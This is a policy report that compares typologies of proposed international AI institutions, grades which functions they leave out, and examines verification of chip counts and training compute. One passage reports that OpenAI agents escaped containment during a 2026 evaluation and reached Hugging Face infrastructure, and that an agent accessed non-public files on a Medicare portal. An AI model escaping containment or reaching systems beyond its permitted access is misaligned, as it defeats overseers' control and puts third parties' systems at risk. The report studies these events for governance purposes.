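# Functions and risks that typologies of international AI institutions leave out

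## What a typology of AI institutions is, and what it is built from

Since 2023, scholars, companies and heads of government have proposed new international bodies for artificial intelligence, from a scientific panel to an inspectorate for data centres. To compare the proposals, researchers write typologies, which sort them into a small number of kinds. A typology usually has three parts. The first is a list of functions, the tasks an institution performs, such as setting standards or inspecting sites. The second groups those functions into a few models of an institution. The third gives each model one or more precedent institutions, existing or past organisations that have done something similar in another field. For example, the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, helps readers picture an AI inspectorate, which does not exist yet.

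### From objectives to models

The procedure is easiest to follow in *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), a paper by eleven researchers from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and several universities. They start with two reasons why AI would need international governance. The first is that its benefits may not reach the societies that need them most. The second is that its harms cross borders. People in one country can use or misuse a model from another, so national rules may fail even within the country that makes them. From these reasons the researchers derive four objectives, which are spreading beneficial technology, harmonising regulation, ensuring safe development and use, and managing geopolitical risk factors. The last refers mainly to the pressure on governments to regulate weakly for fear of falling behind a rival.

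The typology then lists eight functions in two groups. Four concern science and technology: supporting safety research, building consensus on opportunities and risks, developing frontier AI, and distributing access to it. The other four concern rules: setting safety standards, helping countries implement them, monitoring compliance, and controlling inputs such as chips, data and models.

Ho and colleagues then cross the objectives with the functions in a grid of 32 cells and mark each one yes, no or maybe. Harmonising regulation gets a yes only under standards and help with implementing them. Managing geopolitical risk gets a yes only under monitoring and input control, and a no under standards, which makes sense if the worry is that a rival will undercut agreements it has signed. Five of the eight maybes are in the row for safe development and use, the objective that most readers would think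 of first.

A further row records who already performs each function. In 2023 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, the G7 and a few others worked on consensus, international standards bodies worked on standards, and American, Japanese and Dutch export controls restricted the sale of chips and chip-making equipment to China. Much of the row was empty. To fill the gaps, the paper groups the functions into four models, on the grounds that the functions in each group support one another and each group has precedents.

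| Model | Functions | Precedents | Main doubts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission on Frontier AI | Build consensus on opportunities and risks | IPCC and similar panels on biodiversity and ozone | Political interference; thin research base |
| Advanced AI Governance Organization | Set standards, support implementation, perhaps monitor compliance | ICAO, IAEA, FATF | Slow standard-setting; persuading states to join; deciding which systems to cover |
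| Frontier AI Collaborative | Develop frontier AI, distribute access | Gavi and the Global Fund (health partnerships); the IAEA's nuclear fuel bank | Spreading dangerous technology; obstacles that access alone does not remove |
| AI Safety Project | Conduct safety research | CERN; ITER (a fusion experiment) | Getting access to models; drawing researchers away from developers |

A precedent shows that states have agreed to something similar before, and it may also have mechanisms that add detail to a proposed function. Ho and colleagues borrow an incentive to join from civil aviation. States close their airspace to flights from jurisdictions without ICAO certification, and they might likewise restrict AI imports from countries that an AI body has not certified. The climate panel provides a drafting rule, under which government representatives and scientists approve key documents line by line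 and every amendment must be consistent with the underlying scientific report.

Not every function on the list gets that treatment. Input control has its own column in the grid, but the account of the Governance Organization covers standards, implementation and monitoring and does not describe input control separately. In this report, a typology has *developed* a function if it explains a mechanism for it, and has *named* the function if it only mentions the task. If the task does not appear, the function is *absent*. Ho and colleagues call their taxonomy "non-exhaustive", do not argue that their grouping is the most promising one, and leave open whether new or existing bodies should take on the roles.

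### What such institutions would govern

Most of these proposals aim at *frontier developers*, the small group of companies and state bodies that train the most capable AI models. Training adjusts a very large set of numbers, the *model weights*, until the model performs well. Whoever holds the weights can run the model, and because the weights are data, a thief or a careless employee can copy them. As Biometric Update noted in *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?*, nobody can recall weights that have left a provider's control.

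*Compute* is the processing needed to train or run a model. Engineers count it in *FLOP*, single arithmetic operations such as an addition or a multiplication. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. Compute appeals to people who design inspection schemes because it needs physical chips in large buildings and because, as Ho and colleagues observe, a small number of countries host the cloud industry and the chip supply chain. This advantage may not last. Ho and colleagues cite estimates that the compute needed to train a model to a fixed level of performance falls roughly tenfold every two years, so many other developers can soon train a model that at first only a frontier developer could.

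An *AI agent* is an AI system that uses software tools to take actions, such as sending messages, running code or logging in to a website, with little or no human approval of each step. During an evaluation in July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped containment and reached the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In September, the Australian prime minister confirmed that an OpenAI agent had accessed non-public files on a Medicare statistics portal, although a government review found that it had not reached sensitive personal data. Biometric Update, which reports both cases, notes that the systems were still in testing and had no customers.

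### The organisations that recur

Seven organisations turn up again and again in this debate.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) promotes civilian nuclear power and inspects nuclear sites to check that states do not divert material to weapons. It grew out of President Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" speech to the UN in 1953. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) carries out the Chemical Weapons Convention. Its inspectors oversaw the destruction of declared stockpiles and still visit chemical plants. Ho and colleagues do not use the OPCW as a model, but they mention the convention as an example of how fraught negotiations can be over verification, which means gathering evidence that a party is keeping its commitments.

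The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) writes the common technical rules of international flight. More than 50 nations negotiated its founding convention in Chicago in 1944. Regroup Playbook's *Look to the Skies*, a newsletter essay that recommends ICAO as a model for AI, describes the resulting 19 technical annexes of standards, which national regulators implement and enforce. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) does similar work against money laundering and terrorist financing. It sets standards, reviews how well countries apply them and publicly lists those that fall short. Many states that are not full members also adopt its standards.

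The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) assesses published research and reports to governments, but does no research of its own. For the assessment that Ho and colleagues cite, 234 scientists from 66 states drew on 14,000 papers. CERN, the particle-physics laboratory near Geneva, conducts research with equipment that its member states pay for jointly because none would build it alone. The World Health Organization (WHO) is the UN's health agency, and its International Health Regulations require states to notify it of outbreaks that may become an international emergency. Ho and colleagues do not include the WHO among their precedents.

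An organisation such as the IAEA does only part of the work that people credit to it. It belongs to a *regime*, meaning an organisation together with the treaties, courts, funds and practices around it. In the nuclear case, the promise not to build bombs comes from the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The IAEA's board can report a breach, but the power to impose sanctions lies with the UN Security Council. Separate conventions deal with early warning of accidents and with compensation, and a group of supplier states coordinates export controls. Aviation has the same structure. The Chicago negotiators never settled who could fly which routes commercially, so governments worked that out in bilateral deals. Copying an organisation without the rest of its regime may therefore produce inspectors but no agreed response to the violations they find.

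### The setting at the end of 2026

Political scientists describe existing AI institutions as a *regime complex*, a set of overlapping bodies with no hierarchy among them. One 2025 inventory covers more than a hundred, only a few of which matter for what follows.

*Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) traces the UN's steps on AI. Secretary-General António Guterres convened an advisory body in 2023, all 193 member states adopted a Global Digital Compact in 2024, and the General Assembly set up two standing bodies in August 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI assesses evidence, much as the IPCC does for climate, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance brings governments together to talk, but neither inspects anything. The panel released its first thematic brief on 21 September 2026 (Asianet Newsable, *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control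 of Frontier AI Models by Finland*, 2026), and the next Dialogue is due in May 2027. *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (The Brussels Times) reports that Guterres, at a summit in Barbados in November, asked member states to agree by next year on a multilateral framework for AI risks, backed by "independent, credible oversight".

The most concrete proposal for a new institution came from Norway and Finland on the day of the panel's brief. In *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), published by the President of the Republic of Finland, 22 leaders from 20 states and the European Commission ask companies to test models before deployment and give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks. They ask governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious safety incidents. They also ask UN members to explore an institution "able to set standards,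 enable verification, and convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". The call creates no agency and sets no thresholds. The United States, China, Britain and France had not signed at the launch, as Hindustan Times noted in *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). Regroup Playbook later reported that more than 30 countries supported the call.

On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish China's own project, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). According to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), the agreement commits the body to AI that is "beneficial, safe and fair". AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026) lists Russia, Brazil and Cuba among the founders, along with ten African and twelve Asian states. Kazakhstan's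 president praised WAICO at its launch and signed the Norwegian-Finnish call two months later, so the two camps are not entirely separate.

To examine how WAICO differs from similar bodies, Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, scored fifteen AI governance bodies and instruments on how much their founding texts emphasise certain principles. They added the scores for sovereignty, development and openness and subtracted those for rights and safety. WAICO scored +2, the UN bodies 0 and the EU's AI Act −2. They acknowledge the mismatch in comparing an early Chinese statement of purpose with negotiated legal texts. They also wrote before the signing, when WAICO had a name, a host city and a purpose but no specified budget or voting rules.

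Britain, which will hold the G20 presidency in 2027, wants the group to sign a "Manchester compact" on AI that November. In the United States, by contrast, President Trump has dismissed the need for international guardrails, and wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, according to the Associated Press article *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). That month he also brought technology executives together to sign an agreement that relies mainly on self-regulation. An institution that needs American consent therefore has poor prospects for now, whichever precedent it follows.

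### Whether officials use the list as a menu

Omissions from an academic typology matter mainly because officials who have to draft something quickly may treat its list of models as the full set of options. They would then argue about whether AI needs an IAEA or an ICAO, and a function they don't associate with either agency would get no treaty clause or staff.

Officials reason from precedents. Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, compared the institution proposed in the Norwegian-Finnish call to the IAEA, according to Anews, although the text of the call does not mention the agency. Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, said he personally preferred an IAEA-like structure within the UN, but left other options open so that nobody would reject the idea merely for its link to the UN (DCNews, *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman”*). A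 candidate to succeed Guterres wants rules for AI like those for nuclear weapons, according to AFP's *Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons* (2026). Regroup Playbook argues that policymakers have looked to nuclear control more often than to anything else, and proposes a different precedent because the IAEA polices scarce physical material, whereas anyone can copy software.

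None of this proves that a typology shaped anyone's thinking. A remark about the IAEA shows which organisation a leader has in mind, but not why. The analogy also circulated independently of the scholarly typologies. OpenAI's leaders proposed an IAEA-style authority in 2023, and Ho and colleagues cite them. The menu effect is plausible, but the public record described here supports only the weaker claim that leaders invoke one familiar organisation at a time.

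Some evidence also counts against it. At the General Assembly in September, governments asked for a UN convention, a framework convention, mandatory testing, incident reporting and an instrument on autonomous weapons, which is a wider spread than any single precedent would suggest. The Norwegian-Finnish call includes two tasks, shared incident reports and a meeting of states when a model crosses a threshold, that are not among Ho and colleagues' eight functions. Politicians can evidently add items to the list, but the call does not specify who must report, how soon, to whom, or what the assembled states could then decide. A typology that had developed the two functions would have given the drafters a starting point for these mechanisms.

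## What the main typologies include and what they leave out

The more of each function a typology explains, the more it helps treaty drafters. This section tests typologies on eight functions: verification, protection of secret information, notification of incidents, emergency halts, dispute settlement, compensation for harm, coverage of armed forces, and governance of AI agents. The list differs from Ho and colleagues' eight, which also covers tasks such as research and the distribution of access. Several of the functions tested here have counterparts in the nuclear regime, so it is reasonable to look for them in a scheme that borrows from the IAEA.

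### Seven models and 49 proposals

The broadest typology is a literature review, *International AI Institutions* (Maas and Villalobos, 2023), which sorts 49 proposals for new AI bodies into seven models. For each model, it describes the purpose, the commonly cited precedents (35 in all) and others that look promising but that few have explored (24 more). It then reviews the proposals and the objections to them.

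| Model | Usual precedents | A proposal for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific consensus-building | IPCC; panels on biodiversity and ozone | Global AI Observatory with an incident database and a registry of crucial systems |
| Political consensus-building and norm-setting | G7, G20, OECD, conferences of treaty parties | International AI Organisation that begins with informal, non-binding rules |
| Coordination of policy and regulation | ICAO, FATF, World Trade Organization | Body that certifies jurisdictions |
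| Enforcement of standards or restrictions | IAEA; export-control groups | Agency that approves large training runs |
| Stabilisation and emergency response | Financial Stability Board; UN disaster-risk office | Geotechnology Stability Board |
| International joint research | CERN, ITER, International Space Station | Consortium that runs the world's only advanced AI facility |
| Distribution of benefits and access | Gavi, Global Fund, IAEA fuel bank | Frontier AI Collaborative |

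This scheme covers all four of Ho and colleagues' institutions. The Commission on Frontier AI falls under scientific consensus-building, the AI Safety Project under joint research, and the Collaborative under benefits and access. The Advanced AI Governance Organization falls under both coordination and enforcement, because it would write standards and might also check compliance. Two models in the scheme, political consensus-building and emergency response, have no counterpart among the four.

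Maas and Villalobos confine their review to new institutions. Governments could instead rely on the reach of their own laws abroad, apply existing international law to AI, or give an existing organisation new duties. The review describes these approaches in its introduction but does not examine them further. The introduction lists state responsibility, the rules on when a state answers for breaking its obligations, among the doctrines that many international lawyers believe already cover AI.

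Maas and Villalobos list thirteen further kinds of organisation that they did not examine in detail, including international courts, arbitral and dispute-settlement bodies, military alliances, and disaster relief organisations. Possible models include the International Court of Justice, the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body and a European tribunal for disputes over nuclear energy. They left these out because hardly anyone had proposed them for AI in the literature as of 2023, so the omission doesn't show whether AI needs a court.

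### Emergencies have a model but few proposals

Ho and colleagues' list leaves out emergencies, but Maas and Villalobos include a separate model for stabilisation and emergency response. An institution of this kind would look for weaknesses that could turn an accident into a wider crisis. It would also warn governments of incidents, coordinate the response and help states avoid an accidental military conflict.

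They found few proposals for it, however, and describe only two, both for bodies that would do most of their work before anything went wrong. A Global Foresight Observatory would help governments and others prepare for the effects of new technologies. The Geotechnology Stability Board, proposed by Ian Bremmer and Mustafa Suleyman, would coordinate national regulators and stop companies from seeking out the jurisdiction with the weakest rules. It might also block uploads of highly dangerous models.

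Maas and Villalobos list two of the more obvious precedents as unexplored but promising: the WHO's procedure for declaring a public health emergency of international concern, and the 1986 convention on early notification of a nuclear accident.

Still, counting only the proposals under emergency response understates the interest in emergencies, because several bodies listed under other headings would also have emergency duties. Simon Chesterman's International Artificial Intelligence Agency, which the review places under enforcement, would give early notification of emergencies. The Global AI Observatory, placed under scientific consensus, would keep a standardised database of incidents. A body proposed by Gutierrez would send out alerts about dangerous systems, much as Interpol sends out "red notices" about wanted people. The review mentions these alerts under emergency response but describes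 the body itself under enforcement.

Maas and Villalobos also raise a more basic doubt about the model, which is that agreeing on countermeasures and carrying them out may be too hard or too slow for states once a dangerous system is in use. If so, even a well-designed warning system would help only if someone had the authority to act on its warnings.

### Four functions shared among many bodies

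The Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) has a shorter list of four functions: building scientific understanding, setting standards and harmonising regulation, sharing access and benefits, and promoting collective security. The paper assigns each function to several overlapping institutions, on the grounds that different tasks need different members. For instance, nearly all states could negotiate general principles, while a smaller group might adopt stricter standards, and some bodies would need to include companies.

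The Carnegie Endowment also says more than the other surveys about where the precedents fail. The IPCC takes six or seven years to produce an assessment, and a report on AI would be badly out of date by then. ICAO governs a single industry, whereas AI affects nearly all of them. The IAEA deals with scarce materials and large programmes that states struggle to hide, and AI has little that resembles these apart from the most advanced chips. The FATF is a somewhat better precedent. It began as an informal G7 project, but its poor ratings have consequences because banks do less business with countries on its blacklist.

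Collective security covers both emergencies and armed forces. For crises, the Carnegie Endowment cites as models the Financial Stability Board, which G20 countries created in 2009 during the financial crisis, and a WHO hub that tracks disease outbreaks and is present in more than 150 countries. For remote but catastrophic dangers, it suggests asteroid defence, in which states share observations and plan for scenarios that will probably never happen. It thinks a crisis mechanism may be more feasible in the short term than other kinds of security cooperation on AI.

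The paper also predicted that a scientific body would come first, because its work is fairly technical, and that agreement on collective security would be the hardest to reach. This has held up so far. The General Assembly created its scientific panel in 2025, while the Norwegian-Finnish call of September 2026 was still for states to explore an institution that could enable verification.

The UN's advisory body of 39 experts published an interim report in December 2023 and a final report in 2024, both titled *Governing AI for Humanity*. According to the Carnegie Endowment, the interim report assumed that several institutions would share the work but did not settle how closely they should be connected. It suggested a standing scientific body, noted the need to harmonise national rules, and called for poorer countries to have compute, data and existing models. Financial regulators use "macro-prudential"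 supervision to watch the stability of the whole financial system as well as the health of each bank. The experts suggested a "techno-prudential" version for AI, so the UN process, too, was considering system-wide disruption from early on.

### A single design: certifying jurisdictions

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Robert Trager and colleagues, 2023) proposes a single institution rather than a classification. It is useful alongside the typologies because it shows how several functions could work together in sequence. As Maas and Villalobos describe it, states would set up their own AI regulators, and an International AI Organization would certify whether each jurisdiction met international standards for oversight. Other states would then impose trade barriers on uncertified jurisdictions and on any whose supply chains included AI from them. The organisation could also offer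 monitoring services to governments that had not yet built their own capacity.

In this design, a domestic regulator examines the company, so fewer industrial secrets reach an international agency. But other states must trust each government to examine its own companies honestly, with the certificate as their main assurance.

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, contrasts this design with an agency closer to the IAEA, which would monitor companies and data centres and might inspect them itself. He places the two designs on a spectrum. He also notes that ICAO and the FATF, two of the precedents for certification, have no non-proliferation agreement behind them, whereas the IAEA has the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The title of Trager and colleagues' paper limits the scheme to civilian AI, so armed forces fall outside it.

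### The grades

The table below compares the three scholarly surveys. A mechanism counts as "developed" if the survey explains it at least in outline, and as "named" if the survey only reports it in a sentence or two from someone else's proposal.

| Function | Ho and colleagues | Maas and Villalobos | Carnegie Endowment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Developed: a range from self-reporting to inspection of large data centres | Developed: licences, registers of key resources, checks on chips and site visits | Developed: audits of national rules, self-reporting and peer review |
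| Information protection | Developed: separated information and graded model access for researchers; little on inspectors | Named: two proposals that would limit leaks | Named: ICAO keeps the results of security audits confidential |
| Notification of incidents | Absent: no duty or channel for reporting | Named: a model for early warning, but no account of who must report or when | Named: incident tracking and disease surveillance as patterns, but no duty to report |
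| Emergency halts | Absent: input controls, but no power to order a stop | Named: several proposals for bodies that could stop research or use | Named: "trip wires", and OpenAI's idea of an authority that restricts deployment |
| Dispute settlement | Absent: no court, panel or appeal | Named: a court and an arbitration board in single proposals | Named: a feature of ICAO |
| Compensation for harm | Absent: no fund or liability rule | Absent: no proposal for paying victims | Absent: payment for the use of data only |
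| Armed forces | Named: a possible agreement to restrict military AI | Developed: markings on autonomous weapons, limits on where they operate | Developed: codes of conduct and exchanges of information |
| AI agents | Named: research on misaligned systems and defences against them | Named: an agency that traces who is responsible for "rogue" AI | Named: destabilising uses "perhaps by AI itself" |

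Of the 24 grades, six are developed, twelve are named and six are absent. Four of the six absences are in Ho and colleagues' typology, but these gaps are less serious than they look because they never claimed to be exhaustive. In the two wider surveys, the usual problem is that a function has been suggested but not worked out. Maas and Villalobos similarly conclude that most of the proposals they reviewed are vague and do not develop the specific attributes an institution would need.

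Compensation for harm is the only function missing from all three typologies. The Carnegie Endowment discusses how to pay people in developing countries for the use of their data. It suggests as a precedent the Nagoya Protocol, a treaty under which users of genetic resources share the benefits with the countries that provide them. Such a scheme would spread the profits of AI more widely, but if a foreign company's model disabled a hospital's systems, the hospital could not claim anything under it.

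Verification gets the top grade three times, although the bar for that grade is fairly low. Ho and colleagues describe three levels of intrusiveness. States can report on themselves, as they do under the Paris Agreement on climate change. An organisation can check whether each jurisdiction has adopted good rules, as the FATF does. Inspectors can also look for large data centres and visit them. Ho and colleagues warn that consensus gets harder to reach as monitoring becomes more intrusive, but suggest that automated monitoring might allow a closer look without exposing secrets. None of the surveys explains what an inspector inside a data centre would measure, or how.

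The grade for information protection in Ho and colleagues' column applies mainly to the research laboratory they propose. It would separate sensitive information into compartments, give researchers different levels of access and review results internally. Researchers testing a model for dangerous abilities may only need to send it questions through an interface, while those studying its internal workings need the weights, though an older and less sensitive model may do. Ho and colleagues say little about international inspectors, who would come from rival states, except that security protocols could partly address the concern about protecting information.

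Several of the proposals that Maas and Villalobos collected include ways to halt AI development or use. One would create a global watchdog with authority to intercept unlawful attempts to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most tasks. Rumman Chowdhury, a co-author of the paper by Ho and colleagues, proposed a body that could require changes to generative AI models or stop their use altogether. A treaty proposed in 2013 would oblige states to regulate or temporarily prohibit research if experts found "reasonable grounds for concern." Maas and Villalobos do not say how quickly any of these bodies could act or what evidence they would need.

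Gutierrez's proposal comes closest to a complete procedure. A permanent secretariat would draw on an information network and issue alerts about dangerous systems. Developers could contest an alert before an arbitration board, which would also hear complaints from member states. Because the proposal includes both warnings and a way to appeal them, a more generous grader might rate notification as developed. But the review describes the scheme in only a few lines, which don't specify who would have to supply the secretariat with information.

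For military functions, the grade "developed" mostly refers to ways for armed forces to reassure one another, and rarely to an outside body with authority over them. Maas and Villalobos report ideas such as marking autonomous weapons, restricting where they operate and limiting the use of AI in nuclear operations. Most of these would be arrangements between two states with no institution to run them. One exception is a proposed AI Global Authority that would inspect military AI. The Carnegie Endowment considers a treaty that bans or severely limits autonomous weapons unrealistic at present, and prefers codes of conduct and voluntary measures that make each side's behaviour easier to predict.

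The row on AI agents has the most lenient criterion of the eight, since any institutional response to systems that act against their operators' intentions counts. For example, Ho and colleagues suggest that the Collaborative could use its own AI to repair weaknesses in critical infrastructure and spot failures in deployed systems. None of the surveys covers ordinary agents that log in to websites and run code for their users, although agents of roughly that kind caused the incidents of 2026.

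### From sorting options to settling them

A typology and a draft treaty have different purposes, so it would be unfair to judge them by the same standard. Ho and colleagues can set out a range from self-reporting to inspections and leave the choice open. Treaty drafters have to choose a point on that range and specify who inspects, which sites are covered and what happens when a state refuses. If a typology omits dispute settlement, its readers miss an idea, but the parties to a treaty that omits it have to negotiate each disagreement as it arises or fall back on whatever courts they have already accepted for other reasons.

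Belfield's paper falls between the two. It describes four institutions and the steps that might lead to each. The first is domestic regulation, under which companies would notify their government before training a model with more than about 10^26 FLOP and would later submit to risk assessments and audits. An International AI Agency would harmonise and monitor these national systems. A Secure Chips Agreement would restrict exports of the most advanced chips to states that the agency had not found compliant. The fourth, a partnership of the United States, its allies and private companies, would carry out the largest training runs itself.

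Belfield adds detail to several of the thinner entries in the table. He proposes verification in steps, starting with checks on whether companies have published what they promised and ending with trial inspections of data centres. To protect information, he suggests remote checks that reveal whether a chip is busy but not what it is computing. On halts, he says that regulators should stop training runs that break the rules, and that the companies responsible may face sanctions. This covers known violations, but not what a regulator should do in an emergency when nobody yet knows whether a rule has been broken. He sets liability aside in his account of domestic regulation.

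Much of the plan rests on Belfield's stated assumption that progress at the frontier will continue to depend on enormous amounts of compute. He accepts that the scenarios would be "much less motivating" if better algorithms or training across many sites made large data centres less important. The incentive to join would also weaken, because that incentive is access to chips.

The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) starts from a different political position. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge led the work, with contributors from Chinese technology companies and from universities in several countries. The framework is organised by aim rather than by type of institution. Its chapters cover safety, inclusion and the division of responsibilities, and it recommends a system centred on the UN.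 It puts more weight than the 2023 typologies on who should do what, and on giving poorer countries a real say in decisions.

It also uses incident figures that are relevant to the notification gap. Documented AI incidents rose from about 400 in 2019 to more than 7,900 in 2024, according to the OECD's incident monitor. Some of that increase may reflect closer attention. The OECD can evidently count incidents without an international duty to report them, but its count cannot include incidents that companies and governments keep to themselves.

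The two plans are hard to combine. Belfield wants to reward compliance with access to chips, and he thinks an agency of American allies without China is the more likely outcome. The World Internet Conference argues that export controls and technological blockades make states less able and less willing to cooperate. So even if both sides agreed that verification is needed, they would still disagree about what should happen to a state that refuses it.

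In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit organisation, published a draft agreement that is the most specific of the later texts. Its purpose is to prevent the premature creation of superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human abilities. As a treaty text, it gives drafters wording to accept or reject on three subjects where the surveys of 2023 and 2024 mostly offered options. It sets numerical thresholds for compute, provides for "protective actions" and contains an article on disputes. Whether the thresholds could work depends first on how an inspector would establish the amount of compute a developer had used.

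## Checking chips and training runs

An inspector can estimate the compute behind a training run by multiplying four numbers:

training FLOP = number of chips × peak FLOP per second per chip × utilisation × seconds

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that a workload achieves. The manufacturer publishes the peak speed, but the other three numbers have to come from the developer or from the inspector's own measurements. Ho and colleagues list monitoring compliance as a single function, but in practice most of the work is obtaining those three numbers without relying on the developer's claims.

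*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft from MIRI, would ban training runs that use more than 10^24 FLOP in total and require approval and monitoring for runs above 10^22. It would limit further training of models that already exist when the agreement takes effect to 10^23 FLOP, because the weights of many of them are already public. Any group of chips with more capacity than 16 H100s, a widely used AI chip from Nvidia, would have to be kept in a facility open to inspectors. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few private individuals.

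The table shows how long 16 H100s, the largest group that could escape monitoring, would take to reach each limit. An H100 performs about 10^15 operations per second on 16-bit numbers and about twice as many on 8-bit numbers.

| Limit | What the draft requires | Time at 16 bits, 40% utilisation | Time at 8 bits, 50% utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP | Report, approval and monitoring | 18 days | 7 days |
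| 10^23 FLOP | Ban on further training of older models | 6 months | 10 weeks |
| 10^24 FLOP | Ban on all training | 5 years | 2 years |

The last column uses the draft's assumptions, which Scher and colleagues call realistic but optimistic. Most of the difference between the columns comes from the number format, so a treaty needs a rule for counting operations. The draft counts the 16-bit equivalent or the operations actually performed, whichever is higher. In both columns, the 16-chip rule protects well against a forbidden new model, but much less well against forbidden changes to an existing one.

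The same calculation is less reassuring for a large data centre. Ten thousand H100s at 40% utilisation reach 10^24 FLOP in about three days, so a forbidden run of that size would take up only about a tenth of a month's work. Inspectors at a large site therefore need to know what the chips were doing as well as how many there are, while at a small site the count is nearly enough.

### Four claims to verify

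Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper mainly from the American research organisation RAND, divide verification into checks of four claims. The claims are that the developer did the work it declared, that this work complied with the rules, that the declared data centres did no other substantial work, and that no large undeclared data centres exist. If all four are true, there has been no large violation. But a violator needs to defeat only one of the four checks, so the system is roughly as strong as the weakest of them.

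*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) studies several possible agreements under deliberately pessimistic technical and political assumptions. It deals with detecting violations and leaves out who should carry out the checks and what happens after a violation. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, which led the work, describes an ideal scheme as one that proves compliance while keeping both sides' most important secrets safe. Protecting those secrets rules out the simplest method, which is to let inspectors read everything.

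### Registering new chips and finding old ones

A chip register is easiest to start at the factory, because few companies make the parts. According to Scher and colleagues, Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, and the Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the machines that print their finest circuits. Belfield compares this with the nuclear trade, where each item controlled by the Nuclear Suppliers Group has 6 to 59 manufacturers worldwide, whereas many steps in the AI supply chain have one to three. He would start with a registry and a unique identifier for each chip, then add random audits and records of every transfer.

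A register records who owns how many chips and where they are, so that inspectors can check. It needs no new technology, but it needs the cooperation of every country with a chip industry, including China, whose domestic supply chain is growing. The MIRI draft gives governments 120 days to register every group of chips above the limit, with locations and serial numbers where available, and requires an update every 90 days. Owners must give 14 days' notice before moving chips. A broken chip counts as a working one until inspectors have overseen its destruction, so that owners can't remove working chips from the register by reporting them as broken.

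Chips sold before the register opened are harder to account for. Scher and colleagues think a site with 100,000 chips is easy to find and one with 10,000 is probably fairly easy. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100, but the limit they propose is 16. To cover the smallest groups, the register would therefore depend on sales records, interviews with technicians and police work by the governments whose honesty is in doubt.

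Other states can gather some evidence without permission. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes ten methods and sorts them by the consent they require. Satellites can pick up the heat of a large computing site, customs data can reveal an unexplained surge in chip imports, and banks can flag large purchases. Energy use can give a rough estimate of FLOP. But a determined state can conceal a site, disguise it as another kind of facility or spread the chips over many small sites. Wasil and colleagues also think that coarse energy measurements may catch only large violations. They recommend using several methods at once, so that one may catch violations that another misses.

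Using location checks to enforce export controls on AI chips would show how well the checks work before a treaty depended on them. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes video walkthroughs in which a remote auditor directs the camera around a data centre and confirms that restricted chips are where the buyer said they would be. It classes the technique as relatively established and also relatively invasive. Confirming a chip's location does not rule out its use for forbidden work.

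### Declaring a run and telling training from use

Under the MIRI draft, a developer planning a run above 10^22 FLOP must first submit the training code, training data and an estimate of the compute. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve the run in writing. This step also requires no new technology, but it produces only a claim that still needs to be tested.

Most AI chips run finished models for customers, which is called *inference*. The draft would allow inference to continue, so inspectors need to tell it from training. With the methods of 2025, training a large model requires chips to exchange far more data with one another than inference does. Scher and colleagues suggest using this difference by connecting chips with low-bandwidth cables, which would let the owner serve customers but not do much large-scale training.

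Where the cables stay fast, inspectors can measure the chips from outside. *Workload classification* means inferring the type of work from signals such as power draw. Baker and colleagues consider it a useful supplement, but too coarse to establish any of the four claims. More recent research uses finer measurements. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses readings of the electric current in an Nvidia H200 during training, inference and work unrelated to AI, including cases in which training was hidden among declared inference. This is the right test, since a violator would try to disguise training. But a laboratory with one model of chip and its own sensors differs greatly from a data centre with thousands of chips and an uncooperative owner.

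Inspectors can also record the data itself. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes monitoring the main connection between a data centre and the outside world, so inspectors would have one point to guard instead of thousands of chips. This would give them raw evidence of how the owner used the compute, but someone would still have to work out whether the owner declared the work accurately and whether it was allowed. Devices between the chips would reveal more, but according to Baker and colleagues, manufacturers would have to redesign or modify proprietary hardware before such devices could capture all the traffic.

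### Re-running samples and balancing the books

The most direct check on a declaration is to repeat part of the work. The developer hands over saved versions of the model from different points in training, along with the code and data. An inspector picks a segment at random, starts from the earlier version, repeats the training on a trusted computer and compares the result with the later version. A close match is good evidence that this segment happened as declared. Inspectors often can't require an exact match, because such large computations do not always give identical results when repeated.

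Baker and colleagues warn that a developer might be able to fabricate a plausible record of training that never happened, and that tests to catch this are still incomplete. Finding a computer that both sides trust is also difficult. One option is a separate cluster that the inspecting side supplies and operates, while the developer controls what information leaves the building. This wouldn't require a new kind of chip, but both sides would need to negotiate at length before accepting it.

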